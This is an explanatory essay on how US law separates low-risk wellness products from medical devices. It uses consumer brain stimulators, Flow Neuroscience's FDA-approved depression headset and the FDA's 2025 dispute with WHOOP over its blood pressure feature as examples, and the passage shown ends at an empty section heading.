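# Exemptions for low-risk health claims and the oversight of AI chatbots

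## How a product becomes a medical device, and how wellness claims keep it out

Medical device law in the United States and Europe sorts products mainly by purpose. A company that sells a product to diagnose or treat a disease takes on legal duties, often including a government review before the first sale. A company that sells much the same product for relaxation, focus or better sleep usually avoids these duties. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) draws this line. It calls a low-risk product a "general wellness product" if the maker intends it only to support general health or a healthy lifestyle. European law has a similar test, called "intended purpose".

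Consumer brain stimulators and AI chatbots have made the line between wellness products and medical devices contentious. The stimulators pass a weak electric current through the scalp. Companies have sold them since about 2013, mostly for focus, calm or general wellness and mostly without review as medical devices. AI chatbots came later. Companies sell them as wellness apps, companions or general assistants, and many people use them for their mental health.

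A few words of advertising can decide how a product is regulated. If a company advertises that recording sleep, work and exercise in its app, as part of a healthy lifestyle, "may help living well with anxiety", the FDA leaves the app alone. If the company advertises that the app helps treat an anxiety disorder, the app is a medical device and has to meet the rules for one, even if its code and screens are identical. Both claims are examples in *General Wellness* (2026), the FDA's current policy on low-risk products. If the company dropped the word "anxiety" and spoke only of managing stress, the app's legal position would change again, because Congress has excluded software of that sort from the definition of a device.

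### The definition of a device

The definition stands in section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Onel and Chan, in *21st Century Cures Act Provides (Some) Clarity on FDA’s Regulation of Software*, reproduce at length. A device is an instrument, machine, implant or similar article that meets one of three conditions:

- it appears in the official National Formulary or the United States Pharmacopeia;
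- its maker intends it for the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention of disease;
- its maker intends it "to affect the structure or any function of the body".

To be a device, a product must also not work mainly through chemical action in the body or by being metabolised, which is roughly what separates devices from drugs.

The condition about structure and function is very broad. A maker can meet it without naming any disease, by claiming that the product changes how the body works (a structure/function claim). Toning a muscle is a change to the body, and improving concentration is arguably one too, yet the FDA lists both as acceptable wellness claims. The wellness policy therefore excuses products that the statutory definition, read literally, could cover, which goes beyond clarifying the definition.

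Medical devices fall into three classes by risk, and the class largely determines what a company must do before selling one. Companies can sell most class I devices, such as bandages, without prior review. For class II devices, they usually file a premarket notification arguing that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A new class III device, the riskiest kind, generally needs a full application with evidence of safety and effectiveness, which can take years and cost millions of dollars.

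### Evidence of what a maker intends

Because intention matters so much, the FDA needs a way to establish it without relying on the maker's word. *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), a section of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR 801.4), defines intended use by the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for a product's labelling. Evidence of that intent includes claims in labels, advertisements and spoken or written statements, the product's design or composition, and the circumstances in which the company distributes it. Actual use can also show intent if the company knows that people use the product for a purpose it neither labels nor advertises.

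When the FDA last revised this provision, several commenters asked it to look mainly or only at promotional claims. The agency refused. It argued that a claims-only test would let a company avoid regulation by leaving the claim out or printing a false disclaimer such as "not for human use" (Federal Register, 2021). It cited several court decisions. In one, sellers had offered unlabelled balloons of laughing gas in the car park of a rock concert, and the judge remarked that the missing labels might even strengthen the case against them. In another, from 1992, a manufacturer denied that it meant its gloves for medical procedures. Its only customer was the United States government, which bought the gloves solely for medical use, and the court held that they were devices.

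According to the FDA, a seller's claims may matter most when a product has no real effect on the body. A court once classed honey as a drug because the seller called it a cure for various diseases. The agency also holds that a product with a physiological effect can be regulated even if its seller makes no health claims. For devices, the FDA says that a name such as "CardioCalm" can be evidence of intended use. So can the use of ultrasonic waves in a product sold as a massager, since ultrasound does not physically massage tissue.

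How far the FDA can look beyond a company's claims is less certain than the agency's tone suggests. The Supreme Court has never settled whether a product must be sold with health claims to be regulated as a drug or device. In a 2000 case about tobacco, the majority left the question open, while the four dissenting justices wrote that the Act "does not use the word 'claimed'; it uses the word 'intended'". Most of the modern cases also involve drugs with strong effects, sold under labels that were plainly a pretense. These cases are good authority for looking past a label when everything else contradicts it, but weaker authority against a company that sincerely sells an app for stress and finds that some customers use it for depression.

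The 2021 amendment addresses that situation, but its scope is easy to overstate. The older text required a manufacturer that knew of an unapproved use to supply adequate labelling for it. Drug and device companies objected because doctors routinely and lawfully prescribe products for unapproved uses, and the companies know it. The FDA issued a revision in 2017, but it never took effect after an industry petition against it. The present wording, adopted in August 2021, replaces the old sentence with a proviso that the FDA will not regard a firm as intending an unapproved new use "based solely on that firm's knowledge" that health care providers are prescribing or using its device in that way.

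The proviso has three limits:

- it protects only devices that the FDA has approved, cleared or otherwise authorised, or that are exempt from premarket notification;
- it concerns use by health care providers, and says nothing about consumers treating themselves;
- the word "solely" leaves the FDA free to count the firm's knowledge together with other evidence.

One commenter asked the FDA to delete "solely" for that reason, but the agency kept it. The FDA added in a footnote that its position does not apply to products "not already legally marketed as medical products for at least one use". A wellness app with no medical authorisation therefore does not benefit from the amendment, however people use it.

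The maker's knowledge is not necessarily enough on its own to turn such an app into a device. Under the regulation, intent "may be shown" by known use, and the Federal Register notice describes a case-by-case inquiry in which one piece of evidence is sometimes enough and sometimes several are needed. *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, published by the Petrie-Flom Center and written by student fellow Quincy Martin and law student Alex Peile, goes further and counts missing safeguards as part of a chatbot's design.

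### The general wellness policy

The FDA may consider almost anything when it decides what a product is for, but it has announced that it will not examine one large group of products. The policy is meant to spare harmless products a costly review and to save the agency work. A company selling relaxation music, for example, should not have to prove to the FDA that the music is safe. Onel and Chan note that in an earlier edition of the policy, the FDA explained that it did not want to spend its limited resources on products in this group.

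The policy is a guidance document, which binds neither the public nor the FDA. In it, the agency's device centre says it does not plan to check whether low-risk wellness products are devices or, if they are, whether they comply with the rules. Lawyers call this enforcement discretion, meaning that the regulator chooses not to enforce rules that may well apply.

The general wellness policy covers a product only if its maker intends it solely for general wellness use and it presents a low risk to the safety of users and other people. If the company adds one claim outside the permitted kinds, the policy no longer covers the product, even if all its other claims are permitted.

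Most permitted claims do not mention a disease. They concern weight, physical fitness, relaxation or stress, mental acuity, self-esteem, sleep, or sexual function, and the FDA's examples are broad, including enhancing learning capacity and improving the flow of qi "energy". A company may also name a disease, but then the FDA prescribes the claim almost word for word. The product has to promote, track or encourage a healthy choice. The company may say that this choice, combined with other healthy habits, can help lower people's risk of a chronic disease, or that it "may help living well with" one. The link between the choice and the disease must be generally accepted, either in peer-reviewed publications or in official statements from professional bodies such as the American Heart Association. These terms allow an app that coaches breathing techniques to mention migraine, and the sleep and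 exercise tracker from the opening example to mention anxiety.

The value of sleeping well or exercising must be generally accepted, but nobody has to show that the app improves anyone's sleep, or that people with anxiety do better with it than without it. The FDA warns that a product's inclusion under the policy does not establish that anyone has shown it to be safe or effective. But the warning is in a document for industry, and few buyers are likely to see it.

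Whether a product is low risk depends on three questions, and a single "yes" disqualifies it:

1. Is the product invasive, meaning that it pierces the skin or mucous membranes?
2. Is it an implant?
3. Does it involve "an intervention or technology that may pose a risk" to safety unless specific regulatory controls apply, as lasers and radiation do?

The FDA also recommends checking whether it already actively regulates products of the same type. Being in class I, the lowest device class, does not by itself make a product low risk.

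The FDA's examples of products that fail its low-risk test include tanning lamps, because they can cause skin cancer, and a skin-rejuvenating laser, because it can cause burns. An athletic test that draws blood and a neurostimulation product sold to improve memory also fail. All of these dangers are physical. The third question is worded broadly enough to cover psychological harm, such as a self-help program deepening a user's distress, but the FDA gives no example of that kind, so a company working through the checklist could easily overlook it.

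In practice, a product that passes avoids most of the requirements for medical devices. The maker need not register with the FDA, list the product, file a premarket notification, or follow the device labelling rules and the quality system requirements that govern how companies make devices. It also need not report injuries, although injury reports are one way a regulator finds out that a product it considered harmless is not. Some other oversight remains. For instance, the Consumer Product Safety Commission has general authority over consumer products, though mostly not over medical devices.

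### Why software and hardware part ways

Before December 2016, wellness apps and wellness gadgets had much the same legal position, because both relied on the FDA's choice not to enforce device requirements against them. Congress then passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which added section 520(o) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act to exclude five categories of software from the definition of a device. One category, in section 520(o)(1)(B), is software that its maker intends "for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle", as long as that use is unrelated to diagnosing, curing, mitigating, preventing or treating a disease or condition.

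Onel and Chan point out that the FDA had not been actively regulating this category anyway, so little changed in practice. The legal position did change considerably. Under enforcement discretion, the agency chooses not to enforce requirements on products it could regulate, and it can narrow or widen that choice by publishing a new document. The law firm Covington notes that it did so in January 2026 without a formal comment period. That revision concerns body sensors in wearables and does not directly address AI. A statutory exclusion removes a product from the agency's device authority, and apart from some reserved powers, only another statute can reverse it.

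The FDA's *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* (2019) interprets the exclusion as covering software but not hardware. A headset or wristband sold for relaxation is still a device if it otherwise meets the definition, so its maker has to rely on the wellness policy, which requires the product to be low-risk. Software sold for the same purpose is not a device. The FDA therefore moved a number of apps, including those that send daily motivational tips "to reduce stress and promote a positive mental outlook", from its list of products it chose not to regulate to its list of products that are not devices.

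The exclusion also has no risk test. *Is the Software Function Intended For Maintaining or Encouraging a Healthy Lifestyle?*, the FDA's online questionnaire for developers, gives the result "likely not a device" if a developer answers that the software supports a healthy lifestyle and has nothing to do with disease. The question about risk comes three steps later, and only developers whose claims mention a disease reach it. The FDA has been a little inconsistent, though. In its 2026 policy, it still goes through the low-risk factor when explaining why a music app for relaxation is not a device, which the words of the exclusion do not require.

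The FDA reasons that the statutory exclusion does not cover software with a disease-related wellness claim, because a claim about reducing the risk or impact of a disease relates to prevention or mitigation. The tracker that "may help living well with anxiety" therefore depends on enforcement discretion, as a gadget would, and has to be low risk.

| What the company claims | Software | Hardware |
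|---|---|---|
| Helps manage stress | Not a device, by statute; no risk test | Enforcement discretion, if low risk |
| Tracks habits that may help living well with anxiety | Enforcement discretion, if low risk | Enforcement discretion, if low risk |
| Helps treat an anxiety disorder | Device; the rules apply | Device; the rules apply |

The top row matters most for chatbots and brain stimulators. Companies can make the same promise of calm for a chatbot and for a device that sends current through the scalp, but only the stimulator's maker has to consider whether its product is safe enough to qualify for the exemption.

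The exclusion applies to individual software functions, though, and a single product can have several. An app may include both a breathing exercise that is not a device and a depression screening feature that is. The FDA keeps authority over the screening feature and, when reviewing it, may also assess how the breathing exercise affects it.

### The power to bring excluded software back

Onel and Chan describe a statutory provision under which excluded software can become a device again if the FDA finds that its use "would be reasonably likely to have a serious adverse health consequence". The agency has to publish a notice and a proposed order to support that finding. A separate clause preserves its authority over software that meets the criteria for class III.

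Footnotes to the FDA's 2019 guidance apply both the serious-harm power and the class III reservation to the first four categories of excluded software, which include healthy-lifestyle software. That reading deserves some caution, because the guidance is nonbinding and a court would decide the matter on the wording of section 520(o)(3). Akin Gump's *The 21st Century Cures Medical Software Provisions* describes a process to "claw back" "certain software functions", a phrase that leaves open whether wellness software is included. If the serious-harm power does not cover wellness software, the class III reservation would be the main way left to regulate a lifestyle app that proved dangerous but whose maker made only wellness claims, and it covers only the highest class of risk.

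Even on the FDA's reading, the agency would need evidence of serious harm from products whose makers don't have to report it. Congress partly made up for this by requiring a report every two years on the risks and benefits of the excluded software, such as the FDA's *Report on Risks and Benefits to Health of Non-Device Software Functions* (2024). For the 2026 edition, the agency asked for public comments between 14 July and 13 August, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims (2026). It listed topics including user training, escalation pathways and overreliance on software, but companies did not have to respond.

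## Brain stimulators sold for wellness in the United States

Most consumer brain stimulators work by transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS). The user places two electrodes on the head, usually with sponges soaked in salt water under them, and a battery drives a weak, steady current between them. Part of the current passes through the brain. Researchers mostly use 0.5 to 2 milliamps (mA), while doctors use 500 to 900 mA in electroconvulsive therapy.

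A current this weak changes how likely brain cells are to fire but does not make them fire. *Home use of low-intensity transcranial electrical stimulation in clinical practice* (Ramasawmy, Bikson and colleagues, 2026) explains that it does this by slightly shifting the resting voltage across the cells' membranes. The effects seem to build up over repeated sessions, which is why treatment schedules run for weeks. The current also spreads, so a company's claim that its headset targets the prefrontal cortex, the area behind the forehead, can only mean that an electrode sits over that area.

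### From home-built kits to headsets

A tDCS device needs little more than a 9-volt battery, some wire and two electrodes, and the first home users made their own. One of the earliest on record, described in a 2007 article in *The Phoenix*, tried to treat his depression with a device adapted from a Radio Shack electronics set. Interest grew in 2011, when scientists published more than 130 papers on tDCS, over twice as many as the year before. Enthusiasts who wanted to improve their thinking or treat an illness started a Yahoo group and a Reddit forum.

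In spring 2012, two undergraduates at the University of Michigan announced GoFlow, a $99 device that they billed as "the world's first tDCS kit". Two months later they reported a delay over FDA concerns. In 2013 they gave up for personal reasons, though the prospect of trouble with the FDA, which had never contacted them, played a part. They sold their mailing list and web domain to the company behind a headset called foc.us.

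Foc.us came out in the summer of 2013 and was arguably the first finished tDCS headset for ordinary consumers. The company aimed it at gamers and sold thousands. Better-funded firms followed. Thync, a Silicon Valley start-up, raised $13 million and in June 2015 released a $299 phone-controlled stimulator, promising users a "calm vibe" or an "energy vibe". Halo Neuroscience, another start-up, targeted athletes, and by 2017 it had a $749 headset shaped like headphones, the Halo Sport. Fortune (2017) reported the company's promise that stimulating the motor cortex, which controls movement, would help people learn physical skills faster.

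Anna Wexler, who studies the ethics and regulation of neurotechnology, collected the marketing language of nine sellers of brain stimulators in June 2015 for *A Pragmatic Analysis of the Regulation of Consumer Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation*. Foc.us offered to "overclock your brain", and the maker of the ApeX device promised "Be happier. Be focused. Be smarter". Seven of the nine also displayed a health disclaimer, such as a statement that the product was not a medical device. Two sellers based in Hong Kong openly made claims about disease.

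More recent claims are similar. LIFTiD sells a headset that delivers 1.2 mA for 20 minutes a day to "maximize attention, focus and alertness", but says it is "for recreational use only". In July 2026 the online shop Desertcart listed the NeuroMyst Pro, which buyers can set as high as 4 mA, for focus and clarity.

Halo Neuroscience stopped making the Halo Sport, paused operations and joined forces with Flow Neuroscience, a Swedish company that makes a tDCS headset for depression. In 2025, Flow Neuroscience's *The Halo Headset* advertised a new headset under the Halo name to Americans for $599, as a product that "enhances mood, sleep and focus". In March 2026, Samphire Neuroscience was selling Lutea, a headset for women, in the United States from $589.

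### Brain stimulation in the FDA's wellness policy

The FDA's general wellness policy allows most of these claims, but only for low-risk products. The FDA gives "a neurostimulation product that claims to improve memory" as an example of a product that is not low risk, because electrical stimulation can endanger the user.

That reason applies to more than the example. As with the skin-rejuvenating laser, the FDA objects to the technology and not to the claim, since a memory claim is similar to the learning and concentration claims it accepts. A headset sold for focus or calm also sends current through the head, so it is hard to see why the FDA would call it low risk but not a headset sold for memory. Some sellers mention memory anyway. A Desertcart listing for the LIFTiD headset includes memory among the things it improves, although the wording may be the shop's and not the maker's.

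A defender of the headsets could answer that the FDA wrote "memory" rather than "any purpose". Thync also got a more favorable reply when it formally asked the FDA, before launch, how it would classify its product. The company reported that the agency had exempted the product from device requirements because people would use it for recreation. Neither side published the letter, so outsiders don't know the FDA's exact reasoning or any conditions it set. At the time, the wellness policy was only a draft and did not mention electrical brain stimulation.

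A headset that fails the low-risk test loses the FDA's promise not to examine it, but failing the test does not make it a medical device. The seller's only remaining defence is that the headset does not meet the legal definition of a device. If that defence fails, the headset is an unauthorised medical device that stays on the market because nobody has stopped its sale.

### The dispute over enhancement claims

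Whether the defence works depends on how to read the part of the definition that covers products whose maker intends them "to affect the structure or any function of the body". Read literally, it would cover high-heeled shoes, chairs and treadmills. Wexler argues that courts have therefore read it narrowly. In three cases about wrinkle creams that the government seized in the 1960s, judges asked whether the seller's claims had a medical or drug-like connotation. In 2002, the FDA's chief counsel similarly concluded that an implantable identification chip was a device if its maker sold it for health purposes, but not if the maker sold it for security.

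On this reading, a seller who promises entertainment or wellness and makes no medical-sounding claim about the body stays outside the FDA's authority. Several scholars had called for new rules on tDCS, but in Wexler's view they had mistaken a lack of enforcement for a lack of regulation. The FDA can already act against sellers who imply a medical benefit. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue deceptive advertising, as it did with a computer game that supposedly improved children's cognition. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can order dangerous products off the market, and states have their own laws.

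Wexler also doubts that new device rules would reach many users. The rules would miss home-built stimulators and machines repurposed for tDCS, such as those that treat excessive sweating by passing current through the skin. They might also make home users less visible. Wexler would rather see scientists write guidelines on safe use, perhaps under a neutral body that could shield them from liability. The weak point in the case is that agencies may not use the powers they have. Wexler notes that the consumer safety commission may hesitate over a product that looks like a medical device, because the FDA normally handles those.

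In a reply to Wexler, the law professor Patricia Zettler reads the definition differently, arguing that typical enhancement claims are themselves structure/function claims. Attention and memory are functions of the brain, which is part of the body, so a company that promises to improve them intends to affect a function of the body. This holds even if the company mentions no disease or calls the product recreational.

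The disagreement is therefore about whether the definition implicitly requires a claim to sound medical. No court has decided this for brain stimulators, but the closest precedent supports Zettler's reading. In July 2000 the FDA sent a warning letter to the company selling Rejuvenique, a battery-powered mask that applied current to the face for cosmetic reasons. The agency argued that the mask was a device, whatever its maker claimed, because it made facial muscles contract. The company's lawyers replied with 15 pages arguing that a product's intended use, not how it works, determines whether it is a device. The company still applied for clearance, and received it a year later. However, a warning letter is not a final decision, and the FDA's chief counsel took the narrower position only two years after this one.

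The wellness policy gives Zettler some further support. If the FDA believed that memory stimulators were not devices, it would have had little reason to warn their makers that the exemption does not cover them. Many people in the field also prefer to assume the broader reading. Bikson, Ganho-Ávila and colleagues (2023), in *Limited output transcranial electrical stimulation 2023 (LOTES-2023)*, take what they call the conservative position that the FDA may class any such stimulator as a device, including one for wellness or entertainment. They add that the FDA does not have to regulate every product it has authority over, and give the example of ordinary treadmills, which also affect the body but which the FDA leaves alone.

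A test case is unlikely. Small sellers cannot afford one, and companies with investors tend to talk to the FDA before they launch.

### The California recall of 2013

The clearest example of enforcement came from a state. TDCS Device Kit, Inc., a California company, sold a "Home TDCS Device Kit" through its website. The company never claimed that its product treated anything, but it wrote on the site that therapy might be the most promising use of tDCS and mentioned trials in Parkinson's disease, tinnitus and fibromyalgia. An FDA biomedical engineer concluded in a five-page analysis that the company had implied medical uses, and emailed the analysis to the California Department of Public Health.

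In May 2013 a state investigator contacted the company's president, who believed the rules did not apply because customers assembled the kit themselves. A few days later the investigator inspected the premises and issued a notice of violation for making medical devices without a state licence. A second notice within two weeks listed 11 violations, including the sale of unapproved and misbranded devices. The company stopped selling but was slow to organise a recall, so on 28 June the department publicly warned consumers not to use the kit. In July the company emailed a recall to more than 200 customers, and in October the department closed the case.

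The case suggests that describing tDCS research next to a "buy" button can count as a medical claim, and that calling the product a "kit" does not exempt it. It is weak evidence of what the FDA itself would do, because the engineer's analysis was not the agency's formal position and nobody outside the agency knows why it passed the matter on. The FDA may have lacked proof of interstate sales, or may have found a state inspection easier. State officials also mistakenly described the kit as a prescription device, when the FDA had approved no tDCS device for any use.

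Wexler found no other enforcement action against a consumer tDCS seller up to 2015. The FDA does not seem to have sent one a public warning letter since, although a letter to a small firm could easily have gone unnoticed. The agency has acted against a related product. MedTech Dive reported that it warned Wavi, a Denver company, that its headset for recording brain activity lacked premarket approval. Wavi promoted the headset for baseline scans of people who had suffered an injury or worried about their ageing brains. The headset sends no current into the head, but its marketing came much closer to diagnosis than that of stimulators.

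### Home users and the harms on record

The first home users of brain stimulators included people with depression. In Wexler's survey of buyers, published in 2018, most wanted to enhance their minds, but a sizeable minority were treating a disorder, most often depression. This medical use probably does not change the legal status of headsets sold for wellness. In a 1980 case about cigarettes, a federal appeals court held that consumers' behaviour could establish a product's intended use only if they used it "nearly exclusively" for that purpose.

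It is unclear how well the headsets work for healthy people. In *Science* in 2019, Wexler and the neuroethicist Peter Reiner found that both the benefits and the harms of consumer neurotechnology were uncertain, and proposed an independent working group to assess them. Buyers see evidence like that on a pre-order page for the Halo, where Flow Neuroscience reported that "users" had achieved a 51% improvement in mood, 43% better sleep and 30% improved appetite in ten weeks. The company had not yet shipped any Halos, so the figures must have come from people using something else, presumably its depression headset. It also mentioned no comparison group.

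The known physical harms are mostly mild. Users commonly feel tingling or itching and find red skin under the electrodes, and some get headaches. Burns are the main injury. Ramasawmy and colleagues write that burns occur when people don't follow established practice, including at home, but not when they do. They describe an 11-patient trial of home treatment for depression that the researchers had to stop after five cases of skin lesions. Those patients had first received supervised training, whereas consumers have a leaflet or an app to guide them.

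Wexler counted about 10,000 research subjects by 2015 and found no report of a serious adverse event, though at least one study had found that tDCS impaired thinking in some people. Those subjects mostly received a limited number of sessions from trained staff, so their results are weak evidence about the long-term effects of frequent use. In 2013 Michael Weisend, a neuroscientist who studied tDCS for the US Air Force, said of foc.us and home-made devices, "We have zero data on long-term use on anybody's brain." Wright State University (2013), where Weisend worked, reproduced the remark and an admission that he had scars from tDCS burns.

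There is little long-term data on home users, partly because companies that sell stimulators as wellness products do not report injuries to the FDA. Even when a consumer complains publicly, nobody knows how many other people used the same headset without trouble. The absence of recorded serious harm is therefore reassuring about the short, supervised use that scientists have studied, but much less so about daily use over several years.

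### The industry's own standard

With little enforcement from regulators, researchers and manufacturers have written limits of their own. Their standard is LOTES, short for "limited output transcranial electrical stimulation", which first appeared in 2017 and which Bikson and colleagues updated in 2023. It applies to stimulators for any purpose, wellness included. For direct current, the main limits are:

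- an average current of no more than 4 mA;
- a session of no more than 60 minutes;
- a total charge of no more than 6,000 millicoulombs (mC) per session.

Charge is current multiplied by time, so the third limit stops a maker from combining the highest current with the longest session. At 4 mA, a session reaches 6,000 mC after 25 minutes. The standard also limits the current per unit area of skin, and requires makers to test their electrodes and state whether a buyer can reuse them. The reuse statement matters because worn or dry electrodes are a known cause of burns.

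Sellers' published figures allow a rough check. A LIFTiD session delivers 1,440 mC and a Halo session 3,600 mC, both well within the limit. Desertcart lists the NeuroMyst Pro at up to 4 mA for up to 60 minutes. If a user can set both maximums at once, the session delivers 14,400 mC, more than twice what the standard allows. A headset can also meet every electrical limit and still fail the standard on quality control or labelling, which buyers cannot check.

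The 2017 edition described itself as a voluntary standard. Bikson and colleagues now prefer "industry standards", arguing that the requirements largely match international norms and national rules. No regulator enforces LOTES itself. Part of it draws on draft FDA guidance about low-output stimulators, which the agency has since withdrawn and had not replaced as of 2023. Several of the people who wrote LOTES work for companies that make stimulators, including Soterix Medical and Flow Neuroscience. They know the engineering, but they also have an interest in limits that their own products meet. The standard provides little information on whether a headset improves focus.

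### The same headset for depression and for wellness

Flow sells its depression headset and the Halo as two products with separate apps. According to Halo Neuroscience's *What is the difference between the Halo headset and the Flow headset?*, the hardware is identical. Both headsets deliver 2 mA to the same part of the left prefrontal cortex. The company says "their intended uses are different" and warns customers not to use the Halo for depression.

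To sell the headset for depression in the United States, Flow had to go through the FDA's most demanding process. In May 2022, the agency gave the headset "breakthrough" status, which is meant to speed up promising devices. According to the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* database, the agency received the application on 7 August 2023 and made its decision 28 months later, on 8 December 2025. Flow amended the application seven times during that period.

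The main evidence was a trial called Empower, which the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2025) describes. It enrolled 174 adults with moderate to severe depression, 115 in Britain and 59 in the United States. Half used a working headset at home for 36 half-hour sessions over ten weeks. The other half used a sham headset that gave current only at the start and end of each session, so that patients would feel some tingling. Each time, the current rose to 1 mA over 30 seconds and fell back to zero over the next 15.

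Patients' scores on a standard 17-item depression scale fell by an average of 9.4 points with the working headset and 7.1 points with the sham, a statistically significant difference of 2.3 points. Remission, defined as a score of 7 or less, occurred in 44.9% of patients with the working headset and 21.8% of those with the sham. The groups did not differ on a measure of quality of life. Because the sham group also improved, by about 37% from baseline, the Halo's uncontrolled figure of 51% for mood is little evidence of the current's effect.

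*Flow Neuroscience Launches FDA-Approved At-Home tDCS Treatment for Major Depressive Disorder* (Pennic, 2026) reports the headset's arrival on the American market in September 2026 and highlights a remission rate of 57%. That figure comes from the same trial but uses a different depression scale, on which 29% of the sham group also reached remission.

The FDA had two main doubts about the evidence. One was that patients may have figured out which headset they had. Among those with the working headset, 77.6% guessed correctly, while most of the sham group also believed they were getting real stimulation. Expecting to improve can lower a patient's depression score, so statisticians recalculated the result as if both groups had guessed alike. The difference between the groups shrank only slightly, to about 2 points. An additional study of whether people could tell the two headsets apart also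 helped satisfy the FDA.

The other doubt came from a trial in São Paulo, Brazil, that tested the same headset on 210 people with depression. After six weeks, real stimulation showed no significant advantage over the sham, whether or not patients also received online behavioural therapy. One participant who received real stimulation without the online therapy attempted suicide and survived. The Brazilian trial was shorter than Empower, which may explain part of the difference, but the FDA still counted it among the conflicting results that left a "moderate level of uncertainty". The agency concluded that the benefit, "while modest", outweighed the risks, which it judged to be low. Two Empower patients had first-degree burns after using dried-out pads, and both healed.

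Approval brought continuing requirements that do not apply to the Halo as a wellness product. In its approval letter, the FDA (2025) restricted Flow's headset to prescription use and required the company to report any death or serious injury the device may have caused, within 30 days of learning of it. Flow must also tell the agency each year how many headsets it has sold, so that the FDA can work out how common the injuries are.

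| | Flow FL-100 | Halo |
|---|---|---|
| Current and session | 2 mA for 30 minutes | 2 mA for 30 minutes |
| Schedule | Five sessions a week for three weeks, then up to three a week | Five sessions a week for three weeks, then two a week |
| Sold for | Moderate to severe depression | Mood, sleep and focus |
| Buyer | Adult with a prescription | Healthy adult, on the buyer's own judgement |
| Premarket review | 28 months | None |
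| Duty to report serious injuries to the FDA | Yes | None, if it is a wellness product |

The approval record supports both sides of the argument about consumer headsets. Sellers can point out that the FDA examined this same current, used at home for ten weeks and longer, and called the risks low. But the Empower researchers excluded people with a history of seizures, bipolar disorder, heart trouble or recent substance abuse, along with anyone who had a brain implant. They also supervised the first session and then followed the patients by video. Flow Neuroscience's listing for the Halo in Apple's app store describes the headset as a general wellness product for healthy adults, neither approved nor cleared by the FDA, but nobody checks whether buyers are healthy.

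The FDA also wrote that limiting the depression headset to prescriptions was necessary for reasonable assurance of its safety and effectiveness. The reason may be the risks of depression more than those of electrical stimulation, because a clinician has to make the diagnosis and watch for suicidal thoughts. Even so, under the wellness policy, companies should consider whether the FDA actively regulates products of the same type. Since December 2025, the FDA has regulated a product with the same hardware as the Halo, in the highest risk class, which makes it harder to argue that the Halo is a low-risk wellness product.

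While Flow's application was pending, its chief executive at the time, Erin Lee, complained to Medical Device Network about "two standards under one roof". Lee argued that companies with clinical trials had to wait while others could "flood the wellness category with unverified claims". Flow itself entered that category in 2025 with the Halo. Lee's complaint still has some force, because the rules let Flow sell its hardware to Americans immediately if it did not mention depression, the one condition for which it had a successful controlled trial.

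Samphire Neuroscience has made a similar choice. In Britain and the European Union, it sells a headset called Nettle as a certified medical device for menstrual pain and mood symptoms. In the United States, it sells a headset called Lutea for "cycle-linked balance and focus". *Launching Lutea™* presents Lutea as a wellness device with the same scientific foundation as Nettle. In its *Data Pack for Health Care Practitioners*, the company tells doctors that the two headsets share a stimulation platform and act on the same brain regions, and that the claims it may make "vary by market".

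## WHOOP's blood pressure feature and the wellness policy of 2026

The FDA has hardly ever acted publicly against a consumer brain stimulator, but in July 2025 it acted against a much better-known wellness product, a fitness wristband feature that estimates blood pressure. WHOOP, the Boston company that makes the wristband, refused to withdraw the feature. Six months later the FDA revised its wellness policy so that such features could qualify under it, and in June 2026 it dropped the case.

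### The feature and the dispute

WHOOP's screenless band tracks sleep, heart rate and physical strain. In May 2025 the company was also promoting a feature called Blood Pressure Insights. The user calibrates the band once with an ordinary blood pressure cuff. SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature* reports that the software then estimates the user's blood pressure each morning from heart rate and blood flow patterns during sleep. WHOOP said it trained its model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions from over 11,000 members and then checked the results against clinical readings.

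FDA staff spoke to the company twice that month and repeatedly told it that the feature was a medical device. WHOOP disagreed in a letter of 2 June, saying that it did not intend the feature to diagnose or treat disease and that the feature fell under the 2016 exclusion for healthy-lifestyle software. On 14 July the FDA sent a warning letter accusing WHOOP of selling an unauthorised device. The agency listed seizure, an injunction and fines among the possible consequences.

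Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger (2025), in *Blood Pressure Rising*, called the letter aggressive. They noted that it came less than a month after health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., whose department includes the FDA, told a House committee that he wanted all Americans to use wearables.

### Why the disclaimers did not help

The FDA's main argument in its *Warning Letter* (2025) was that blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high and low blood pressure, so a company that sells an estimate of blood pressure intends a diagnostic use even if it never mentions a disease. The agency pointed out that it had already cleared other blood pressure monitors whose labels did not mention diagnosis. WHOOP gave users a daily range and midpoint instead of an instant reading, but the FDA thought this made no difference.

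WHOOP's wording and design strengthened the FDA's case. The company had promised "medical-grade health & performance insights" and written that "higher blood pressure may be an indicator of poor sleep". It also showed readings on a green, yellow and orange gauge with a target range. The FDA held that disclaimers could not outweigh what the company had designed the feature to do. It cited people's use of the feature to monitor their hypertension as evidence that the disclaimers did not work, but it did not say how many people were doing this.

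The FDA answered WHOOP's second defence by disputing the feature's purpose, though it could have argued instead that the exclusion covers only software and the feature depends on sensors in the wristband. The agency argued that an estimate of blood pressure is not "unrelated" to disease, and that telling users their poor sleep might come from high blood pressure does not encourage a healthy lifestyle. WHOOP had itself conceded that the effects of blood pressure on sleep and performance were "not well understood or widely studied".

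The FDA added that the feature would fail the wellness policy's risk test anyway. If the band gave a falsely low reading, a person with hypertension might feel reassured. A doctor who then measured high blood pressure might attribute it to nerves at the clinic, and the patient could go without treatment for a disease that often has no symptoms and can lead to stroke or heart failure. The FDA did not allege that WHOOP's readings were inaccurate, but the danger of inaccurate readings is a good reason for someone other than the seller to check them.

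Karow (2026), a medical device consultant, objects in *WHOOP, There It Is* that the FDA's main argument would make a bathroom scale a medical device, because doctors use weight to diagnose obesity. The FDA would presumably answer that it has a record of regulating blood pressure monitors. But then whether a measurement is medical depends partly on the agency's past practice, which a company cannot work out from the statute alone. Karow also notes that other fitness trackers use colour zones, and that "higher" blood pressure can mean higher than the user's own average.

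Karow also criticizes WHOOP for selling the feature only in its most expensive subscription, alongside features that the FDA had cleared as medical devices. In Karow's view, this encouraged customers to see the feature as medical while WHOOP told the FDA that it was not.

### How the case ended

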